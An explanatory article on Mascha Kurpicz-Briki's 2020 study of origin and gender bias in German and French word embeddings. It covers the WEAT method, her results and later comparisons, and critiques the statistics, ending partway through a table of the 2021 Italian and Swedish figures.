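# Mascha Kurpicz-Briki's study of origin and gender bias in German and French word embeddings

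## What did the study ask, and how can bias in word embeddings be measured?

*Cultural Differences in Bias?* is a study of German and French word embeddings by Mascha Kurpicz-Briki of the Bern University of Applied Sciences. She presented it on 25 June 2020 at a joint meeting of SwissText and KONVENS, two conferences on the computer processing of language (SwissText, 2020), and it appeared in the proceedings, CEUR-WS's *SwissText & KONVENS 2020* (2020). Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words in software that handles text. Earlier researchers had shown that English embeddings reproduce stereotypes about gender and ethnic origin, and Kurpicz-Briki wanted to know whether German and French ones do too. She found that they do, though some tests that showed bias in English did not show it in the other two languages. In *Social stereotypes in pre-trained language models*, a summary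 for general readers, Kurpicz-Briki (2020) wrote that the differences were "presumably" due to culture and society.

Her opening example there is Google Translate. When "She is an engineer. He is a nurse." is translated into Turkish and back, the engineer becomes a man and the nurse a woman. Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the program has to choose a gender when translating back, and it does so from patterns in the text it was trained on.

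### Words as vectors

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word appears capture its meaning. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so an algorithm that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from its neighbouring words will give the two similar lists. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of some 300 dimensions. The direction of the whole arrow represents the word's meaning, and a single number in the list usually means nothing that a person could name.

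The usual measure of closeness is therefore the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0 because they are at a right angle. The cosine ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way.

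Kurpicz-Briki tested fastText vectors, which are ready-made word embeddings from Facebook's AI laboratory. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues describe in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018) how they trained these vectors on Wikipedia text from September 2017 and the May 2017 edition of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. The German text contained about 66 billion tokens (roughly, running words) from the web and 1.4 billion from Wikipedia, and the French text contained 68 billion and 1.1 billion, so around 98 per cent of the material came from the web. A program sorted the web text line by line according to language, not country, so Swiss, Austrian and German pages all contributed to the same German vectors.

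During training, the algorithm tries to predict each word in the text from the sum of the surrounding words' vectors, with a separate weighting for each position. It then adjusts the vectors to make the next prediction a little better. A word's final vector is the sum of one vector for the whole word and one for each run of five characters in it, so *Mathematik* and *Mathematiker* (mathematician) share many of the same character-run vectors.

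These embeddings are static: a word has the same vector in every sentence. German *Bank* means both a bench and a bank, and one vector represents both. Contextualized embeddings, such as those of Google's BERT model, change with the sentence. They already existed in 2020, but static vectors were easy to download and took little computing power to use. Training your own takes a great deal of time and computing power, as Kurpicz-Briki points out, so developers often used a public set. Researchers did too. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which compared how well embeddings capture similarity of meaning in different languages, used the same 300-dimensional fastText vectors. A stereotype in the downloaded file is then present in every program that uses the file, although later researchers have questioned how well a bias score predicts harm in such a program.

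Word vectors can be added and subtracted. If one subtracts "Paris" from "France" and adds "Berlin", the nearest word should be "Germany". Grave and colleagues got 72.9 per cent of such puzzles right in German and 73.6 per cent in French. In a 2016 paper that Kurpicz-Briki cites, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same arithmetic and got the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". One analogy is weak evidence of bias, because anybody can search a vocabulary of millions of words until they find something offensive. A proper test needs word lists chosen in advance and a way to tell a pattern from chance.

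### From reaction times to cosines

Psychologists had faced a similar problem with people, who may not know their own associations or may not want to admit them. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to get around this problem. A person sorts words using two keys. In one round, flower names and pleasant words share one key, while insect names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, insect names share a key with pleasant words. People sort faster when they already associate the two categories on a key, and the difference in speed between rounds measures the strength of the association. The same procedure can measure associations with ethnic groups by using first names instead of flower and insect names. Psychologists still dispute what a slow answer reveals about a person's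 attitudes.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the IAT to word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) keeps the IAT's design but replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

A WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In WEAT6, X contains eight male names (such as John, Paul and Mike) and Y contains eight female names (such as Amy, Joan and Lisa). List A contains career words such as "salary" and "office", and list B contains family words such as "wedding" and "parents". Lists work better than single words because most words have several meanings, and using several words reduces the noise this creates.

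For each target word w, one takes its average similarity to the A words and subtracts its average similarity to the B words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value for "John" means that the name lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic adds up these associations over each target list and takes the difference:

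s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Could a difference of that size be luck? To find out, one pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes the statistic again for each split (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). The p-value is the share of splits that beat the real one:

p = Pr[ s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) ]

Two lists of eight names allow 12,870 splits. If hardly any of them gives a larger difference than the split into male and female names, then gender is a good description of what separates the words. (In their prose Caliskan and colleagues speak of shuffling the attribute words, but their formula regroups the targets.)

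The last quantity is the effect size, d:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

### A small example, and a ceiling

Suppose there are only four target words. The two in X have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y have associations of −0.04 and −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, so they differ by 0.14. The population standard deviation of the four values is about 0.073, so d is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.92, well above the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally count as large.

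The p-value looks quite different. Four words split into two pairs in only six ways:

| First pair | Second pair | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 (the real split) | −0.04, −0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.10, −0.04 | 0.06, −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.08 | 0.06, −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.04 | 0.10, −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.08 | 0.10, −0.04 | −0.08 |
| −0.04, −0.08 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.28 |

The real split scores highest, but four words are too few to rule out chance. There are only six possible splits, and the real one is usually counted among them, so p cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, which is far above the customary threshold of 0.05.

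When the two target lists are equally long, d can never exceed 2, so it could not have been much larger in this example. Let δ be the distance from the overall mean to either group mean. Because the lists are equally long, the overall mean lies halfway between the group means, and the numerator of d is 2δ. The variance of all the words together is δ² plus the variance within the groups, so the standard deviation is at least δ and d is at most 2. In the example δ is 0.07, so δ² is 0.0049; the spread within each pair adds 0.0004, and the square root of 0.0053 is the 0.073 above. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the same bound in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. The limit is lower with the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. If a paper reports a WEAT effect size of 3 for equal lists, its author must have divided by something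 other than the standard deviation of all the words.

If all four associations in the example were divided by ten, d would still be 1.92, because its numerator and denominator would shrink equally. So d measures how cleanly the two lists separate, but is a poor measure of how strong the associations are. Psychologists' labels for effect sizes also transfer poorly to word lists. Random splits into two lists of eight words give values of d that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2/√15, or about 0.52, so a "medium" effect of 0.5 is about what one should expect from shuffling.

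WEAT can also find no bias when individual words are biased. Suppose X contains one word with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.10, and Y contains the same pair of values. Each word is clearly more associated with one attribute than the other, but the group means are equal, so d is 0. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that an embedding is free of it.

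### The English results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests on GloVe, a set of English vectors with 300 dimensions that its makers had trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. That is more than ten times what the German or French fastText vectors had. All ten tests came out significant and in the expected direction, starting with the harmless finding that flowers are more pleasant than insects. They then repeated the tests on word2vec, another set of vectors, which came from Google News. Kurpicz-Briki later adapted the four tests in this table:

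| Test | Target words | Attribute words | d (GloVe) | p (GloVe, rounded up) | d (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT5 | European American and African American names | pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.28 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| WEAT6 | male and female names | career and family words | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 |
| WEAT7 | mathematics and arts words | male and female words | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| WEAT8 | science and arts words | male and female words | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 |

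WEAT6 has the most striking result. Its effect size of 1.81 is close to the maximum, and it means that more than four fifths of the variation among the sixteen names lies between the male and female lists. For WEAT7 the share is under a third, and the p-values of 0.018 and 0.027 in the two sets of vectors are only moderately strong evidence. From these numbers alone, WEAT7 would be a sensible guess for which of the four tests would fail in another language.

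The names in WEAT5 come from a hiring experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 job applications to American employers, varying only the names, and candidates with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. The embedding places those names closer to words like "joy" and "friend" than it places the African American names.

Such tests pick up facts about society as well as prejudice. In a companion analysis, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women in the embedding and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. An embedding that puts "nurse" near "she" may therefore reflect who works as a nurse, but a developer can still have good reason to keep that association out of a program that ranks job applicants.

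They also warned against interpreting WEAT results like IAT results. The "subjects" in a WEAT are words rather than people. Its p-value concerns the choice of words in a list, and the texts used to train the vectors do not represent any one population.

### Why English may not be a guide

Some of the English lists have no obvious translation. African American first names are tied to the history of the United States, so anyone running WEAT5 in German has to decide which names fill the same role in a German-speaking society. Kurpicz-Briki used common names from each language region of Switzerland. Even a plain word like "executive" may have a translation that is rarer or has an extra meaning. The embeddings are also trained on texts written by different people about different societies, and if the stereotypes of those societies differ, the vectors should differ too.

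Grammatical gender, which German and French nouns have and English nouns do not, is a less obvious obstacle. The German words for mathematics, algebra and geometry are all feminine. They take the article *die*, as do the words for woman, sister and daughter, and the pronoun that replaces them is *sie*, which also means "she". An algorithm that learns from neighbouring words cannot distinguish this grammatical pattern from a social association between women and mathematics. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) report that the grammatical effect is the larger of the two. WEAT7 and WEAT8 are directly exposed to it because they compare nouns for school subjects and art forms with male and female words. If one of these tests finds no bias in German, the stereotype may be missing from the texts, or grammatical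 gender may be offsetting it.

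## How were the English tests adapted to German and French, and what did they find?

Kurpicz-Briki first ran her WEAT code on English vectors and reproduced the results of Caliskan and colleagues, so a programming error is unlikely to explain any test that failed in German or French. This check did not cover the word lists, which she had to rebuild for each language. She translated ordinary words such as "love" and "salary" but replaced the first names. She also designed two new tests for German, GER-1 and GER-2.

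The table lists her conclusions beside the English effect sizes. A result counts as a bias if p is below 0.05. The German figures come from Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki's *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings* (2024), which reprints them.

| Test | English (GloVe) | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT5: origin of names, pleasant and unpleasant words | d = 1.28 | bias | bias |
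| WEAT6: male and female names, career and family | d = 1.81 | bias | bias in part |
| WEAT7: mathematics and arts, gender words | d = 1.06 | no significant bias (d = 0.23, p = 0.65) | no significant bias |
| WEAT8: science and arts, gender words | d = 1.24 | no significant bias (d = 0.11, p = 0.83) | no significant bias |
| GER-1: fields of study, gender words | – | bias (d = 1.74, p < 0.001) | – |
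| GER-2: reason and emotion, gender words | – | bias (d = 1.43, p = 0.002) | – |

### Swiss and foreign names

For the German WEAT5, Kurpicz-Briki put common names from German-speaking Switzerland in place of the European American names, and names of foreign origin in place of the African American ones. Code for a student thesis at Heidelberg University contains a copy of her German lists, from which these examples come:

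| List | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Majority names | Brad, Matthew, Emily, Anne | Peter, Hans, Ursula, Verena |
| Minority names | Jamal, Tyrone, Aisha, Latoya | Mehmet, Dragan, Fatima, Svetlana |
| Pleasant words | joy, love, peace, laughter | Freude, Liebe, Frieden, Lachen |
| Unpleasant words | agony, evil, war, failure | Qual, böse, Krieg, Versagen |

The copy may not match the original word for word, because the code also has a step that replaces words missing from a set of vectors. In the copy, each list of names has eight men's and eight women's names. The pleasant list has seven words, one fewer than the English list, because it omits "friend". Kurpicz-Briki may have left it out because German would have forced a choice between *Freund* (a male friend) and *Freundin* (a female one). The lists can differ in length because WEAT averages over the attribute words.

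The Swiss names are the most common ones in the German-speaking region according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office. Wambsganss, Swamy and colleagues (2022), in *Bias at a Second Glance*, used the German lists to look for bias in students' feedback on each other's work, and they too report that the names came from census data. (They give the languages of the 2020 study as German, Italian and Spanish, which is a mistake.)

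The foreign names are a mixed group. Mehmet and Elif are Turkish, Dragan and Vesna come from the Balkans, and Mohamed and Ibrahim are common across the Muslim world. The English test compares white Americans with one minority with a particular history, whereas the German test compares the Swiss majority with foreigners in general. A positive result therefore cannot show which of these groups is furthest from the pleasant words in the embedding. At least one name, Ladina, is misplaced, because it comes from Switzerland's Romansh-speaking region. Such an error is more likely to reduce a difference between the lists than to create one.

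Kurpicz-Briki found the bias in both languages, as the local names were closer to the pleasant words than the foreign names were. The title of SocietyByte's 2021 article on this kind of bias, *When Mehmet and Peter are not the same*, uses one name from each German list.

The result could arise even if nobody had written that people called Mehmet are unpleasant. *Krieg* (war) is on the unpleasant list, and German news pages may well mention names like Mustafa and Mohammad in reports about wars more often than Ursula. The vectors would reflect that pattern too. A program that used them to score job applicants or customer complaints would be no fairer because the bias came from war reports rather than insults.

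Thirty-two names can be split into equal halves in about 601 million ways. Checking them all is impractical, so Kurpicz-Briki's program estimates the p-value from random splits. The version she described in 2021 draws 100,000 of them, which is plenty to tell whether p is above or below 0.05.

### Career and family

Adapting WEAT6 required fewer decisions about society. Kurpicz-Briki used the most common male and female first names in each Swiss language region, so the French test used names from French-speaking Switzerland. The German names were presumably the same as in WEAT5, but split by gender, with Peter and Hans on one list and Ursula and Verena on the other. She translated the career and family words.

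"Executive" is hard to translate into German because German normally has separate words for a male and a female holder of a job, and the male form would add a gender to a list that should be neutral. In 2021 Kurpicz-Briki used *Führungskraft*, literally "leadership force", which can mean a manager of either sex. Other career words have several reasonable translations. Her 2021 list had *Verwaltung* for "management" and *Werdegang* for "career", while the business words in Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki include *Management* and *Karriere*. Of the eight words, only those for salary, office and business are the same on both lists.

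The German test confirmed the English result, with male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words. The French test confirmed it only in part, according to Kurpicz-Briki's later description. A single WEAT produces one effect size and one p-value, so a partial confirmation could mean that two versions of the French word lists gave different results, or that the association was in the expected direction but not significant at the 0.05 level. Either way, the French evidence is weaker than the German, which is a little surprising because this test had the strongest result in English.

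### Mathematics, science and the arts

Most of the words in WEAT7 and WEAT8 are school subjects, art forms and family members, which are easy to translate. WEAT8 also contains Einstein, NASA and Shakespeare, which Kurpicz-Briki kept because they are known internationally. Pronouns are harder. English "her" can be *ihr* in German, but *ihr* also means "their" and the plural "you", and all of these uses share one vector. Kurpicz-Briki changed some of the German wording because of peculiarities of the language, and later acknowledged that this might have affected the results.

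Neither WEAT7 nor WEAT8 found a significant bias in German or French. This is not very surprising for WEAT7, which had a weak result in English, but the effect size for WEAT8 fell from 1.24 in English to 0.11 in German. If the German lists kept the English length of eight words each, both German effect sizes are well within the spread of about 0.52 expected from random shuffling.

The published p-values of 0.65 and 0.83 are about twice as high as expected from the formula in Caliskan and colleagues' paper, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With sixteen target words and effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.11, that formula should give roughly 0.33 and 0.42. The published values fit a test that counts differences in either direction. Neither result is statistically significant under either test.

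Anne Lauscher and Goran Glavaš had already run German versions of both tests on fastText vectors in 2019. Their effect sizes were 0.46 for WEAT7 and 0.05 for WEAT8, and neither was significant. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki suspect that translation explains why these figures differ from Kurpicz-Briki's. For example, Lauscher and Glavaš translated "dance" as the verb *tanzen*, while Kurpicz-Briki used the noun *Tanz*. But neither of the two separately translated sets of lists showed significant bias, so a single word choice is unlikely to explain its absence. A problem that affects any German translation, such as grammatical gender, could still explain it.

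### A test built from Swiss universities

For GER-1, Kurpicz-Briki used student statistics to find the five fields of study in Switzerland with the most women and the five with the fewest, then compared their closeness to male and female words. The male-dominated fields were electrical engineering, mechanical engineering, computer science, microtechnology and physics. Veterinary medicine was among the female-dominated ones.

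The effect size was 1.74, close to the maximum of 2. The difference between the two lists accounts for at least three quarters of the variation among the ten fields. This strongly supports her view that the embedding reflects who studies what in Switzerland, even though its training text came from the whole German-speaking web.

Grammatical gender is unlikely to explain why the German list of male-dominated fields as a whole was more closely associated with the male words. The usual German names for four of the fields (*Elektrotechnik*, *Informatik*, *Mikrotechnik* and *Physik*) are feminine nouns, so grammar should pull them towards the female words.

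Physics is on the male-dominated list in GER-1 and also on the science list in WEAT8, where the German result was close to zero. These results are consistent because physics can lie close to the male words and still contribute little to WEAT8 if the arts words lie equally close to them. The WEAT8 result therefore does not show that every science word is gender-neutral in the German vectors.

### Can ten words give a p-value below 0.001?

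The p-value for GER-1 looks too small at first. If the fields are the target words, as the school subjects are in WEAT7, there are only ten target words, which can be split into two lists of five in 252 ways. The real split is one of these, so p cannot be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004.

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from Kurpicz-Briki's group, follows Caliskan and colleagues in counting only regroupings whose statistic is strictly greater than that of the real split. The real split itself is not counted, so p is 0 if it ranks first among all 252 and about 0.004 if one regrouping scores higher. With lists of five words, p cannot fall between those two values, so "p below 0.001" can only mean that no regrouping scored higher.

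That is the best result the test can produce, but it doesn't support a p-value as low as 0.001. A fairer figure is 0.004, or 0.008 counting equally large differences in the opposite direction. Both are well under 0.05, so the result is still statistically significant.

The ten words are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and no counting rule can fix this. *Elektrotechnik* and *Mikrotechnik* share the character sequences in *-technik*, so their fastText vectors would be somewhat alike even if people wrote about the two fields quite differently. The permutation test does not account for this, because it treats each field as if it could have been on either list independently of the others.

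### Reason and emotion

GER-2 is based on a contrast from the 18th century, when German writers commonly described men as rational and women as emotional. Kurpicz-Briki took words for reason and emotion from a historical account of these supposed characters and compared them with male and female words. She later described the source only as a historical document. A plausible candidate is the historian Karin Hausen's 1976 essay on the "polarization" of the characters of the sexes, the best-known account of this contrast.

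The effect size was 1.43, with a p-value of 0.002. In vectors trained on text collected in 2017, words for reason were closer to the male words and words for emotion were closer to the female words. The p-value is not puzzling in the way the one for GER-1 is, because the lists of target words were probably longer than five words each. Two lists of five could only give a p-value of 0 or at least 0.004.

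Grammatical gender could have contributed to this result, depending on the nouns. *Verstand* (understanding) and *Geist* (mind) are masculine and *Empfindung* (sensation) is feminine, but *Vernunft* (reason) is also feminine. GER-2 shows that the association is still present in the text, but it doesn't prove that German speakers still believe what people believed in the 18th century. A web page that criticizes the old stereotype puts "women" near "emotion" just as a page that repeats it does, and the training algorithm can't distinguish the two.

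### What Kurpicz-Briki concluded

Kurpicz-Briki concluded that German and French embeddings also contain social biases, though not always in the same form as English ones. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because she found five clear positives and a partial one. If none of the biases existed, ten tests at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce 0.5 false positives on average.

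In her view, the two German tests also show that researchers who start from the society in question can find biases that no translated English list would reveal. She has good evidence for this. Someone who had stopped after WEAT7 and WEAT8 might have concluded that German vectors contain no link between gender and academic subjects, but GER-1 found a strong one.

Kurpicz-Briki worried mainly about applications built on such vectors. A program might treat the real imbalance between men and women in Swiss engineering courses as fixed, and reinforce it. For instance, a tool that recommends degree courses could steer women away from computer science because few women have studied it so far. The 2020 tests measured distances between word vectors and did not include any such application. She named measuring the effects in applications as one of the big challenges for future research, along with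 working out how people and algorithms should cooperate so that somebody examines automated decisions critically.

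## Do the results show differences between cultures?

Kurpicz-Briki attributed the differences between English, German and French to culture and society. In 2021, she and Tomaso Leoni, then an intern at her institute, looked for more evidence by running the same four tests on the Italian and Swedish fastText vectors. They wrote in SocietyByte that the results strengthened the hypothesis that stereotypes take different forms in different languages and cultures.

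### The case for culture

The table adds their verdicts, with p-values, to the earlier ones.

| Test | English | German | French | Italian | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT5: origin of names | bias | bias | bias | bias (0.012) | bias (0.040) |
| WEAT6: career and family | bias | bias | bias in part | bias (0.019) | none found (0.126) |
| WEAT7: mathematics and arts | bias | none found | none found | bias (0.04995) | bias (below 0.001) |
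| WEAT8: science and arts | bias | none found | none found | none found (0.49) | bias (0.002) |

The best argument for a cultural difference comes from WEAT6. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni suggested that Swedish vectors lack the career and family bias because Swedes are used to mothers with careers. They cited figures that put the share of mothers working full-time at 83 per cent in Sweden, 55.7 per cent in France, 34.8 per cent in Italy and 30 per cent in Germany. The test results fit this order, with the bias found in German and Italian, partly in French and not in Swedish. But four countries are very few, and the explanation came after the results. They also cited earlier work in which Swedish vectors placed civil engineers and statesmen nearer to men, and midwives and nurses nearer to women, so Swedish text is not free of stereotypes about work.

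They explained the WEAT7 and WEAT8 results by language family. English and Swedish are Germanic languages, while French and Italian are Romance. German is also Germanic but doesn't fit the pattern, and they thought their changes to the German wording might be responsible.

Kurpicz-Briki cites the psychologist Susan Fiske, who argues that stereotypes about gender and age are similar across cultures while those about ethnicity, race and religion vary. The study's results show the opposite pattern, since the origin test found bias everywhere and the gender tests did not. One reason may be that Kurpicz-Briki chose new names for each country but translated most of the other words, so every origin test had a good chance of finding a local prejudice.

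The 2020 test of origin bias in German had used a list of foreign names that mixed many groups, so they now compared the sixteen most common names in German-speaking Switzerland (eight men's and eight women's) with eight names from Kosovo, four from North Macedonia and four from Turkey. These were the three most common countries of origin among Swiss residents from European countries outside the EU. The Swiss names were closer to the pleasant words (d = 1.03, p = 0.002). Two further tests, one for men's names and one for women's, used words for success and failure at work, such as *Führungskraft* (manager) and *Sozialhilfe* (welfare), and both had p-values below 0.01. They also proposed BiasWords, a method that draws new word lists from the nearest neighbours of words in the existing tests and runs WEAT on them.

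The Swiss tests are useful evidence about German vectors, but they cannot show that two cultures differ because they don't compare German with another language.

### Was it the translation?

A translated test can fail because of a poor word choice. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) provide a check on this in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, because they independently translated the English lists into six languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. Where a translation had male and female forms, they included both.

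Lauscher and Glavaš's German versions of WEAT7 and WEAT8 showed no significant bias either, although they used *tanzen* where Kurpicz-Briki used *Tanz*. That choice could matter a little, because *Tanz* is a masculine noun and may pull the arts list slightly towards the male words, while the verb has no gender. WEAT7 did come out higher with *tanzen*, but WEAT8, which also contains the word, came out lower. Lauscher and Glavaš also used different vectors, from a version of fastText trained on Wikipedia alone.

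In Italian, too, both teams found a significant bias on WEAT7 and none on WEAT8. This agreement is further evidence that individual word choices don't explain the failures.

One obvious problem with the Italian lists is that *suo* appears among both the male and the female words, because Italian possessives agree with the thing owned and *suo* can mean "his" or "her". This doesn't affect d or p. Each gender list has eight words, so *suo* adds one eighth of its cosine to both the male and the female average, and subtracting one average from the other cancels it. Each association is then 7/8 of what the other seven pairs would give, and multiplying every association by the same factor leaves d and p unchanged.

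Any single word list, translated or not, is also only a small sample of the words someone could have chosen. In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) had 24 German speakers and 24 Italian speakers write their own lists for tests of harmless biases, such as flowers against insects. The effect sizes varied widely among the lists within each language.

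### Was it grammatical gender?

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, tried to remove grammatical gender from the same kind of fastText vectors that Kurpicz-Briki used. They took 6,000 masculine and feminine nouns for inanimate objects, such as the sun and the moon, and trained a simple classifier to predict each noun's gender from its vector alone. The classifier was right more than 96 per cent of the time.

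The classifier works by finding a direction in the space along which masculine and feminine nouns differ. If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from a word's vector w by subtracting the part of w that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w · g is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. After they removed one direction, a new classifier still got about 75 per cent right. So they found and removed another, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than guessing. Then they ran the bias tests again.

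| Association | English d | German d, before and after | French d, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with science, women with humanities | 0.88 | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.43 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.66 | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.77, 1.14 |
| Masculine nouns with male words, feminine nouns with female words | – | 1.55, 0.30 | 1.82, 0.40 |

The last row measures grammatical gender itself, which the procedure greatly weakened. The science bias rose by 0.19 in German, half of the original gap of 0.38 between German and English. In French it rose by 0.13, less than a quarter of the original gap between French and English. After the correction, the German science bias was significant (p = 0.02) but the French one was not (p = 0.10).

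This makes a cultural reading of the German WEAT8 result harder to defend. German vectors do contain a link between men and science, at least when science is compared with the humanities rather than with poetry and dance. The word lists differ, so Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan have not shown that the same correction would make WEAT8 significant. But the usual German words for science, technology, physics, chemistry and astronomy are all feminine, while *Tanz* (dance) and *Roman* (novel) on the arts list are masculine, so grammatical gender should weaken the association between men and science that WEAT8 measures in German.

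McCurdy and Serbetci come closer to a controlled experiment. They trained their own vectors on film and television subtitles, using 5,700 documents that existed in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, so the stories were the same in every language. They found a reliable association of men with career and women with family in English (d = 1.6) and Dutch (1.0), but not in German (0.85, p = 0.08) or Spanish. Differences in what Germans and Americans write about careers can hardly explain this, though the translators' habits might explain a little of it.

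They then split the German career and family words by grammatical gender. The association disappeared among masculine nouns but was significant among feminine nouns, with an effect size of 1.1. The association between a noun's grammatical gender and words for men and women was much stronger, at 1.9. These vectors were trained on fewer than three million words per language, compared with billions for fastText, so the exact effect sizes may differ in fastText vectors.

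Swedish, like Dutch, has two noun classes, common and neuter, that do not correspond to masculine and feminine. If grammar were the cause, WEAT7 and WEAT8 should detect bias in English and Swedish but do so less reliably in German, French and Italian. The first table shows roughly this pattern, and the grammatical explanation, unlike the one based on language families, does not need to treat German as an exception. But grammar does not explain everything, because Spanish also has masculine and feminine nouns, and Lauscher and Glavaš found both biases there, with effect sizes of 1.47 and 1.16.

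Grammar is also a poor explanation for the results of Kurpicz-Briki's version of WEAT6, because its targets were first names and the test is about the gender of those names.

### Were the texts and names comparable?

Results can differ greatly within one language, so differences between them don't necessarily reflect culture. When Lauscher and Glavaš trained several algorithms on the English Wikipedia, the test of European American and African American names gave 1.40 with GloVe and −0.18 with fastText. With GloVe vectors trained on English tweets, neither the mathematics test nor the science test gave a significant result.

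WEAT7 and WEAT8 both succeed with English fastText vectors, so the choice of algorithm does not explain why they fail in German, but the text might. Lauscher and Glavaš suggested that German texts really are less biased, since the German Wikipedia is too large for a lack of material to explain the low scores. But their Turkish results are a reason for caution. Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, scored −0.88 on mathematics and 1.72 on science. If these scores reflected culture, they would mean that Turkish writers associate mathematics with women and science with men.

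The amount of text also varies between languages. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni report that German made up 5.5 per cent of Common Crawl and Swedish 0.7 per cent. They also tested Romansh, a Swiss language with fewer than 4,000 Wikipedia articles. Only one of five tests found a bias. They attributed this to the small quantity and narrow range of the text, rather than to Romansh speakers being less biased.

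Names are a bigger problem because WEAT5 did not compare the same groups in every language. The Swedish test compared local names with Afghan, Indian and Syrian ones, in proportion to the size of each group. For Italy, Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni found no official list of foreign names, so they used the foreign names that got the most clicks on a baby-name website. These include Kevin, Jennifer, Sharon and William, which reflect naming fashions more than immigration.

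The ages of people with the chosen names could affect the WEAT6 results. The German-speaking Swiss names, such as Hans, Ursula and Verena, are common in the whole population and typical of older adults. The Swedish names, including Liam, Noah, Alice and Ebba, came from a Statistics Sweden table of names given to newborns. On web pages from 2017, many people with those names would be small children. Boys and girls of that age both appear near words like "parents" and "family", and neither has a career. The choice of names could therefore explain the lack of measured bias in Swedish, regardless of whether Swedish mothers have careers.

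In German, by contrast, the career and family result remains strong with different names. Lauscher and Glavaš kept the English names, including Paul and Lisa, and still got an effect size of 1.59.

Even perfectly matched lists would compare languages rather than countries, so the German vectors cannot show whether Swiss stereotypes differ from German ones.

### Significant in one language, not in the other

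To claim that two languages differ in bias, one has to test the difference itself. If a test gives p = 0.04 in one language and p = 0.06 in another, only the first counts as a bias, even though the results are almost the same. In the subtitle vectors, for example, the Dutch and German effect sizes are close (1.0 and 0.85), but only the Dutch one is significant.

The effect size was lower in German than in English by 0.83 on WEAT7 (0.23 versus 1.06) and by 1.13 on WEAT8 (0.11 versus 1.24). With lists of eight words, each effect size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.52, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.73 (0.52 × √2). The two gaps are therefore about 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations, short of the roughly 2 that researchers usually want before they rule out chance.

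This calculation is rough because it uses the scatter expected if there were no bias and ignores that the German words are translations of the English ones. A better test would use the translation pairs. The two gaps point the same way, but they are not independent evidence, because WEAT7 and WEAT8 share most of their arts words and many of their gender words. Neither gap is clear proof of a difference between the two languages, let alone between two cultures.

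For this reason, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño reported confidence intervals instead of p-values. An interval shows the range of effect sizes that fit the data, so readers can see how much the ranges for two languages overlap.

### The 2021 figures do not fit together

One can find a further problem in the Italian and Swedish results with arithmetic alone. Regrouping the target words to calculate p does not change the standard deviation over all of them, so ranking the regroupings by the test statistic or by d gives the same order. A large d must therefore go with a small p, and a d near zero with a p near 0.5 (or near 1, if the test counts differences in both directions).

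The last column below gives the approximate one-sided p-value that each published effect size (d) would produce with word lists of the published length. Kurpicz-Briki and Leoni reported effect sizes without their signs, so each p-value applies only if the effect was in the expected direction.

| Test | Published d | Published p | p expected from d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian WEAT5 | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
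| Italian WEAT6, names from Italy | 3.08 | 0.019 | d is impossible |
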